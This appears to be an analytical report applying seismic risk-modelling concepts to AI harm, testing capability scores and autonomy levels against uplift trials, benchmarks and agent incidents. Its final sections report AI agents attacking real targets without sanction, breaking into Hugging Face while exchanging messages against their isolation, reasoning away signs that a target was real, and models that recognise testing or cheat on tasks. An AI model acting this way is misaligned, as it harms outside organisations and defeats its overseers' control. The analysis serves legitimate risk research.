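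*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It divides the evidence for risk models into historical records, experiments and expert judgement. The paper is about risk models in general, but many of the problems it describes would also affect tests of efficiency and sufficiency.

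**Incident records** describe real damage, so they are the most direct source for both tests. But they rarely include the other columns of the table. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it. Without the name of the system, researchers can't look up its capability score, let alone the harness or computing budget.

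Failed attempts are also missing from most records. Attackers reveal little about their work and usually mention only successes, while companies may conceal attacks to protect their reputation. This reporting bias can make a measure look more efficient than it is. For example, if the true dispersion is 1 but only attacks with above-median losses for their score become public, the recorded losses would have a dispersion of about 0.6.

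Reporting bias can also distort the sufficiency test. The workshop participants worried that developers publicise favourable examples and leave out failures. If one developer reports only minor incidents and another reports everything, the developer's identity will seem to predict damage even if it has no effect on damage.

Incident records could also support back-testing, which compares a risk model's predictions with past losses, but the participants pointed out that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. Even accurate totals would provide little information about scatter. The SaferAI models, for example, multiply four factors, so an estimate with twice the true number of attacks and half the true loss per attack would still match the yearly total.

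Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that AI capabilities and the figures on cyberattacks change together over time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to AI. In the residual test, score and date are therefore strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, the test would show on average only about 10 percent of the date's true effect. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, it will also be harder to find recent attacks carried out without AI for comparison.

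**Simulated networks** are the closest equivalent to an engineer's building model. Researchers can repeat the same attack while changing only the harness, the computing budget or the target, and record every failure, so simulations are well suited to the sufficiency test. Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards such open-ended tests, including those of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Damage in a simulation is measured by a proxy, such as the number of steps completed, and converting it into losses requires another damage function. Modellers also find it difficult to represent how real defenders respond during attacks that can last for weeks. Researchers must also decide which attacks to simulate, and the Van Nuys study showed that the ranking of measures can change with the set of events. Nobody has an equivalent of the seismic hazard model for estimating how often each kind of cyberattack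 should appear in that set.

Both incident studies and simulations need accurate capability scores. The workshop participants listed several reasons to doubt these scores, including developers who tune systems to a benchmark, systems that recognise when someone is testing them, and the lack of a standard format for reporting results. Random errors in the scores make the estimated damage function too flat and increase the scatter around it. If errors account for a fifth of the variance in recorded scores, the slope shrinks by a fifth. If one developer inflates its scores, its systems will do less damage than expected from their scores, and the measure will fail the sufficiency test for developer.

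**Uplift trials** compare the results of people given access to an AI system with those of people who work without it. Random assignment prevents differences in skill from biasing the comparison. A trial of one system can show how much results vary between people at a single score, much like running many earthquake records at one intensity. But it can't show how damage changes with the score, because every user has a system with the same score.

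Trials are also slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and new systems soon make trial results outdated. Some trials would be impossible, such as a realistic trial of state espionage. Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials for partial validation, which means checking individual parts of a risk model against measured results. For the SaferAI models, a trial could check the estimated probability of success at one step of an attack.

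**Expert judgement** can supply a provisional damage function and suggest which features to check, but it can't support either test on its own. The workshop participants observed that experts struggle to make informed estimates without data from tests or incidents.

### Many runs, few models

Simulations can produce thousands of runs cheaply, but runs of the same model are not independent. If a model has a weakness that its capability score doesn't reveal, the weakness affects all of its runs. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that the runs are worth when estimating an average:

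$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Suppose researchers run five models 200 times each, and half of the scatter in the results comes from differences between models. The 1,000 runs are then worth about ten independent observations. Increasing the total to 10,000 runs on the same five models would leave the figure at about ten, because it can't exceed the number of models divided by the share of the scatter that comes from differences between them.

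The true figure may be lower still, because the formula treats the models as unrelated. Successive models from one developer may share training data and methods, and therefore have the same weaknesses. Different skills within a model are also related. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Tests of closely related skills therefore provide less information than their number suggests.

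The shortage is especially severe for a capability score, since each model has only one score. Five models give five points for fitting the damage function, however often researchers run them. With five points, the slope must be 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with 2.0 in a large sample. Earthquake engineers face a milder version of this problem, since the 479 recordings from Californian buildings came from 35 earthquakes and so contain at most 35 different magnitudes.

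Features that researchers can change while using the same model are much easier to test. Suppose they run one model 500 times with each of two harnesses, and the standard deviation of log damage between runs is 0.7. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in damage would be about 9 percent either way, because any weakness of the model affects both sets of runs. The same design works for the computing budget and the target, but not for the developer or the model's release date, which are fixed for each model. Also, a harness that makes no difference for one model might still matter for another.

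## How do capability scores fare?

The closest evidence on how well capability scores predict harm comes from a laboratory trial, a simulated network attack and comparisons between tests. It suggests that scores predict other scores fairly well, but there is much weaker evidence that they predict what people achieve with a system's help.

### Four kinds of score

**A single benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a format in which the system has to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Human experts scored only 22 percent under these rules, so a score of 40 percent doesn't mean that a system knows 40 percent of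 virology. The score also depends on which questions the testers use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 questions without images, out of 279. (Cybench, one of the key risk indicators that Murray and colleagues used, is also a single benchmark.)

**A composite** combines many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

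$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, its value on the index. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is its slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A five-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and by 2.9 on one with a slope of 0.21. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began.

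**The time horizon** comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. In its basic form, the calculation fits this curve to a system's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. Hours are easier to understand than index points, but multiplying the time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,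 although both are tenfold increases.

**The number of steps completed in a simulated attack** is the most direct of the four scores. The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI agents on a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Every attempt starts from the same point of entry, which makes attempts comparable. The steps may not be equally hard, so the difference between 10 and 12 steps may be much larger or smaller than the difference between 20 and 22.

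### Predicting other tests

Without data on harm, researchers have mostly checked whether one score predicts another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of METR's time horizon from their composite score, using about 60 percent of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The composite explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

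The dispersion that remains is √(1 − R²) of the original, or 39 percent with the composite and 62 percent with the median benchmark. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the dispersion, so the median benchmark would need about 2.5 times as many as the composite. This comparison is rough because the test group apparently contained only about ten models, and fewer for most single benchmarks.

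Separate data also support the composite's ranking. *Messier* (2026), a collection of recorded agent runs, yields a ranking of 74 models that correlates at 0.84 with Epoch's.

However, agreement between tests is weak evidence about harm because tests can share the same faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers may have trained models on benchmark data, which inflates scores. Most benchmarks also use tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites a case in which systems with high scores for writing code still introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40 percent of their solutions.

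METR tried to address this in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though their time horizons on checkable tasks had kept growing exponentially.

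Some researchers now test scores against outside results. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) does this for common-sense benchmarks, using two criteria that resemble the engineering ones. The first is whether differences in score correspond to differences in a relevant outcome. The second is whether a benchmark adds information once general capability is known, which is close to a sufficiency test of general capability.

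### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical outcomes comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

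Hong and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on that test. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who gave novices similar models and asked them to answer benchmark questions on a screen.

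| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| On screen: Virology Capabilities Test, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| On screen: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, average score | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Laboratory: cell culture, share who succeeded | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: core sequence, share who succeeded | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Across all eight sets of on-screen tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The models do well on this kind of test, which makes the gain less surprising. In the laboratory, the novices also needed manual skill and had to notice when the model was wrong. For DNA assembly, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents.

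The laboratory result is too imprecise to show that AI was useless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution that the result may not hold for newer models.

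The spread of outcomes within the group that had AI is more useful for judging efficiency. Everyone in that group had access to the same models, so the capability scores were the same for all of them, but 53 succeeded at cell culture and 24 did not. That split has about 0.9 bits of uncertainty, out of a maximum of 1, and the capability score can't reduce it. Because the trial was run at a single score, it can't show whether higher scores would have helped.

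The study gives a reason to distrust expert estimates of how scores translate into harm. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core sequence. Their prediction for the AI group was five times the actual rate. SaferAI's risk models rely on experts for the same kind of conversion, from benchmark results to the probability of success.

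Equipment may matter too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that require software, includes one check in a real laboratory. In that check, an OpenAI model from the same period as the trial wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. A robot removes the need for manual skill, but the task differed from the one in the trial, so the results aren't directly comparable.

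### Finishing an attack

In the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation, the same system finished the attack in some attempts and failed in others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) consider the simulation the best public proxy for what AI agents can do in long attacks, but say it does not directly estimate success in real cybercrime.

Averaging the steps completed over several attempts hides how often a system finishes the attack. On a 32-step attack, an average of 16 steps could come from a system that always stops halfway, or from one that finishes half the time and otherwise fails at the first step. If the damage happens only at the end of the attack, only the second system causes any.

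Even for systems that fail in a regular way, the number of steps poorly predicts the number of completed attacks. The figures below assume that every step has the same probability of success and that one failure ends the attempt.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

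Between the first row and the third, the average number of steps increases less than threefold, while completed attacks become 15 times as common. The share of attempts that finish would be a better candidate for an intensity measure, but it takes many attempts to estimate. A system that finishes 4 of 10 attempts could have a true rate from about 17 to 69 percent.

### When the same model gets different scores

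The harness is an obvious feature to check for sufficiency because it can change the score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two results for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

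The time horizon can be just as unstable. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as METR's original plot indicated, the counting rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

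Both examples show that the measurement is unstable, but neither involved any damage, so they don't show that damage depends on the harness or on cheating. To find out, researchers would have to run the same simulated attacks with both harnesses. If the better harness also led to more damage, a score from the standard harness would be insufficient, but one measured with the attacker's own harness might still be sufficient. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models would assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. This favours scores measured with the attacker's harness, though an AI model would then have a separate score for each harness.

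There is some evidence that the developer matters even after accounting for a system's composite score. Ho and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the scores their composite predicted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This comparison resembles the engineers' residual test, with benchmark scores in place of damage. Ho and colleagues call the results weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. If the pattern holds more generally, two systems with the same composite score could differ in how much they help with an attack that depends on code.

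The user is another feature to check. In the laboratory trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Heavier use did not significantly predict success at cell culture, and prior biology experience did not significantly change the effect of AI. These tests had little statistical power, so results could still depend considerably on the user. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI averaged 25 percent. A more skilled user could presumably have got more out of a model with the same capability score.

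### Scores at the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. Those systems then get nearly the same score, even if they cause different amounts of damage.

Under Epoch's formula, a model at 165 on the index should score 98.4 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, and a model at 175 should score 99.8 percent. When the index began, a ten-point gap would have corresponded to roughly a fourfold difference in time horizon. On this benchmark, it changes the score by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as the random error on a test of 100 questions.

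Benchmarks saturate at the top of the scale, where damage is likely to be greatest. Peak ground acceleration can keep rising in stronger earthquakes, but a saturated benchmark gives the same score to a strong system and a much stronger one. The damage function therefore becomes vertical at the top, and dispersion increases there because one score covers a widening range of capability. An average over older, weaker systems could hide this increase.

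*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study which found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were already saturated. In biology, models came close to the maximum score or outperformed people on parts of LAB-Bench, so researchers replaced it with a harder set of more than 1,900 tasks, described in *LABBench2* (2026). A harder replacement can distinguish between systems again, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so a damage function fitted to the first version would not apply to the second.

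The 32-step attack has the same limit, since no system can complete more than 32 steps. Composites have no maximum, but they depend on benchmarks that do. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a system that scored above 90 percent on nearly every benchmark would have no value on the index until someone built harder tests. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

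### The general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Statisticians describe this pattern with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores. If this factor also accounts for most of the differences between models in harmful skills, a composite score across benchmarks could be nearly as informative as a test designed for one hazard.

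Zhu examined 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Only 96 versions of AI models (a version is one model at one setting) had results on all 12. Of the three factors he extracted, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared.

He then hid each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other 11. The table gives the typical error in standard deviations of the hidden score. The last column converts these errors into bits using the approximation log₂(β₁/β₂) from the sufficiency test.

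| Information used | Typical error | Share of variation explained | Gain over a single average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale of the model | 0.741 | 46% | −0.64 bits |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% | 0 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% | +0.13 bits |

The three factors beat the average by only 0.13 bits. In the Van Nuys hotel study, spectral acceleration beat peak ground acceleration by more than 1.3 bits on the fitted records. The advantage of several factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these methods fitted the data less well.

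One number therefore captures most of the information useful for predicting another benchmark. This doesn't show that one number is enough for AI hazards, because none of the 12 benchmarks tested cyberattacks or laboratory virology. Zhu also cites other studies that found three and eight factors, with the count depending partly on the statistical rule. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every model four separate ability scores, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

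A general factor describes the models in the sample and may not describe an unusual one. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. Someone who relied on the index would underestimate the danger of a model trained mainly for virology. A specialised test could add a lot of information about such a model, even though it adds little about most others.

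The general factor is also correlated with release date, which explains about half of its variation in Zhu's data. In a residual test, the score would therefore absorb about half of the date's true effect on harm. A capability score could then appear sufficient even if newer systems were more harmful for other reasons, such as better tools.

### How often each score will occur

In the risk integral, the hazard curve for a capability score would give the number of harmful attempts per year that use a system scoring above each level. Published trends cover only how fast the best score is rising.

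Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. By their conversion formula, the time horizon doubles about every four months. Continuing this trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper bound is more than eleven times the lower, even though the forecast assumes a constant pace.

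The pace of improvement may already have changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR obtained 1.9 on the company's index because it included models that were not yet public. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't fully check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

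In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes what these trends mean by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's plot implied. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, so both findings could be right. If they are, a forecast of the index is not a forecast of useful capability, let alone of harm.

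Even current scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with an interval from 146.6 to 152.6. That overlaps with the interval for o3 (143.9 to 148.9), an OpenAI model released seven months earlier. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. A damage function fitted to one version of the index would need to be refitted for the next.

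The larger gap concerns how people use AI systems. Criminals don't all have the best system, and old models remain available after better ones appear. If the typical attacker is between 6 and 18 months behind the best public model, and horizons double every four months, that range alone makes the attacker's time horizon uncertain by a factor of eight. Seismologists can estimate how often each fault produces an earthquake, but for AI, Anterola and colleagues had to choose the yearly number of attacks and their success rates themselves, and they describe these values as illustrative until better data exist.

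## How does autonomy level fare?

Autonomy level would probably make a poor intensity measure by itself. In tests from 2026, AI agents with the same freedom to act behaved very differently depending on the model, which counts against sufficiency. Those tests all ran at one autonomy level, so they can't show how much harm increases from one level to the next. Published autonomy scales have only five or six levels, which limits efficiency.

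### Published scales

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents into risk tiers, traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role.

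Anthropic rates its own research on a different scale, from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale runs from 0 to 5, based on how much of the work in a task AI does.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Epoch AI: the AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Marginal: occasionally convenient |
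| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Assists: speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Approver: decides only in specified risky situations | Leads: completes most of the task while a person supervises |
| 5 | Observer: can only monitor | Autonomous: needs little or no human involvement |

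The same word can mean different levels on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with one by Morris and co-authors, who name their levels after the AI's role. "Consultant" is level 2 on Morris's scale, where the AI contributes only when a person invokes it, but level 3 on Feng's, where the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. An incident database that recorded only "consultant" would mix the two levels.

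The scales in the table also measure different things. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a very capable agent stays at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. On Epoch AI's scale, a task's rating can rise because the AI has become better at it, because people supervise it less, or both. Since Epoch's scale partly measures capability, autonomy would be hard to separate from a capability score in a sufficiency test. Epoch also calls its ratings "quite subjective".

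Neither scale clearly accounts for automated supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system. An agent whose risky actions need another AI's approval could therefore count as level 4 even if no person sees those actions.

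### Granted, sustained and practised autonomy

Granted autonomy is what the developer or deployer permits. Feng and colleagues' scale describes this kind of autonomy, which they treat as a design decision and separate from what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that is allowed to run all day without supervision but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous and not very powerful.

Sustained autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do before it needs help, is a capability score. METR's time horizon is one measure of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result of "at least" 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

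Practised autonomy is what people let the agent do in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, a programming agent, works before it stops. The researchers looked at the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise continued smoothly across the release of new models, which led Anthropic to suggest that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. (The 45 minutes are not directly comparable with METR's 16 hours, which is the time a skilled person would need for the task.)

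The three can differ within a single run. Suppose a company configures an agent to ask before it deletes files, but the user turns on automatic approval. The granted level is 4, the practised level is 5, and the agent may be able to work for ten minutes or ten hours before it gets stuck. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users do. For predicting damage, practised autonomy is the closer analogue of ground shaking at a site, because it describes the supervision that took place. Granted autonomy is easier to record because it is known before the run starts.

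### Running the tests on ordered categories

The usual efficiency test fits a straight line to log damage and log intensity, so it depends on the distances between intensity values. Autonomy levels 1 to 5 are only ranked, and the step from 1 to 2 may not matter as much as the step from 4 to 5.

An analyst who ignores this can misjudge losses badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the median loss from a harmful run is $1,000 at levels 1, 2 and 3, $2,000 at level 4 and $20,000 at level 5. With equally many runs at each level, a line fitted to the logarithm of loss against level number predicts about $8,000 at level 5, less than half the actual median, and about $2,100 at level 3, roughly twice the actual median.

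The remedy is to give each level its own average:

$$\ln D_{ij} = m_j + e_{ij}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}^2}{N-K}}$$

D_ij is the damage in run i at level j, m_j is the average log damage at that level, N is the number of harmful runs and K is the number of levels. The dispersion β is now the typical spread within a level. Calculating it separately for each level is also useful, because unsupervised agents might produce both the mildest and the worst outcomes. An analyst can still use the order of the levels by requiring that m_j never falls as the level rises.

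Practicality can be measured by the ratio of median damage between neighbouring levels instead of the slope b, which would depend on how someone numbered the levels. In the example, the ratio is 1 between levels 2 and 3, and 10 between levels 4 and 5.

To test sufficiency, one compares runs only with others at the same level. For the probability p that a run does any harm, a suitable regression is

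$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + c\,X$$

where a_j is a constant for each level and X is another feature, such as the capability score. If the level is sufficient with respect to X, then c is zero.

### How few levels limit efficiency

A scale with five levels can make at most five different predictions, so any differences in autonomy within a level add to the dispersion. To see how much, suppose that log damage depends only on a continuous degree of autonomy and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A perfect continuous measure would leave no dispersion. The table shows how much remains when the runs are sorted into levels.

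| Grouping | Remaining dispersion |
|---|---|
| Five levels with the best possible boundaries | 0.57 |
| Three levels with the best possible boundaries | 0.87 |
| Two levels with the best possible boundaries | 1.21 |
| Levels filled like Anthropic's research work in August 2026 | 1.02 |

The last row uses figures from Mint. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at level 4, more than 90 percent at level 3 or above, and nothing at level 5. Assuming 9 percent is below level 3, roughly 65 percent is at level 3. With so much of the work at one level, a six-level scale separates it less well than a three-level scale with good boundaries. Estimating the median loss with a standard error of 10 percent would take over 100 independent harmful runs at a dispersion of 1.02, compared with 32 at 0.57.

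Coarse levels can also distort the sufficiency test. If companies give their most capable models slightly more freedom within level 4, capability will seem to predict damage among level 4 runs even if only freedom matters. Finer levels would reduce both problems, but people would probably disagree more about which level a run belongs to.

### Outcomes at one level of autonomy

Four sets of cybersecurity tests give counts for agents that acted without anyone approving each step. All of these agents would fall at or near level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

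In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one evaluation 122 times with seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

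AISI later compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, as Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports.

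| Test | Runs or agents | Overstepped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | about 1,200 | about 700 | 58% |
| AISI, July 2026, seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 29.2% |
| AISI simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 6.3% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 3 | 0.002% |

These are counts of behaviour, which is only a proxy for damage. Business Standard reports that the most serious attempts in AISI's runs failed.

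The AISI runs count against sufficiency, because knowing which model was running still helped predict the outcome when the level of autonomy was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one or two runs, so Mythos 5 accounts for eight or nine of the ten runs with such actions. That is roughly half of Mythos 5's runs, if each of the seven models had about 17. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions.

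Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, so there are 0.41 bits of uncertainty about whether a run will involve one. Knowing the autonomy level removes none of that uncertainty, while knowing the model removes about 0.2 bits, or half. The 0.2-bit figure is somewhat overstated because it comes from the same runs that revealed the pattern, and it would be smaller if Mythos 5 had more runs than the other models.

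The simulation supports the same conclusion. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance would be about 0.006, and it would be lower with more runs.

**Communication between agents.** The scales don't record whether agents can communicate, though this probably matters a great deal for damage. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that joined in would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, they provide about as much information as ten independent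 observations, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 31 points. One could also count the whole incident as a single event.

AISI's runs have a milder version of this problem, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. If all seven models were equally likely to overstep, the probability that ten independent cases would involve at most two models would be about 3 in 100,000. If the ten runs amounted to only four independent episodes, that probability would be about 11 percent. The evidence against sufficiency is therefore weaker than it appears from the raw counts.

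The models also differed in capability, so autonomy level and capability score together might predict what autonomy level alone can't. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and attacked more often.

But Anthropic's three incidents don't fit a simple rule that more capable models do more harm. Help Net Security describes how the models reacted to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a model's tendency to stay within its task is separate from its skill.

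AISI researchers found further evidence when they recreated the July evaluation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A capability score would not reveal this gap between answers and actions. Researchers could test whether the gap matters once capability is known by comparing models with equal scores at the same autonomy level.

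The share of runs that went wrong was nearly 4,000 times as high in AISI's July tests as in Anthropic's review. Much of the difference probably comes from internet access, which AISI gave its agents deliberately. Anthropic's runs were meant to be sealed off, and the three incidents happened because of a misconfiguration. The two organisations also counted somewhat different things. Still, an autonomy level based only on the user's role would be the same for all these runs.

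### Is autonomy part of exposure?

One could object that granted autonomy doesn't describe the hazard at all. In a catastrophe model, building a house on a fault adds to exposure but doesn't make the earthquake stronger. Similarly, if two companies use the same AI model and only one lets it act alone, the difference seems to lie with the company. Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision, independent of capability, supports this objection.

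The objection works best when the company harms itself. If an agent deletes its owner's database, giving it access to that database is much like building on a fault. The objection works less well when the victims are outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how much freedom OpenAI gave its agents. The exposed assets are also the same whether or not someone approves the agent's actions.

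The hazard also includes more than the AI model if one assesses the whole system, as Jackson and colleagues do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) looks for hazards by examining a system's capabilities, knowledge, affordances (what its setting allows it to do) and the areas of society it could affect. Freedom to act without approval fits among the affordances.

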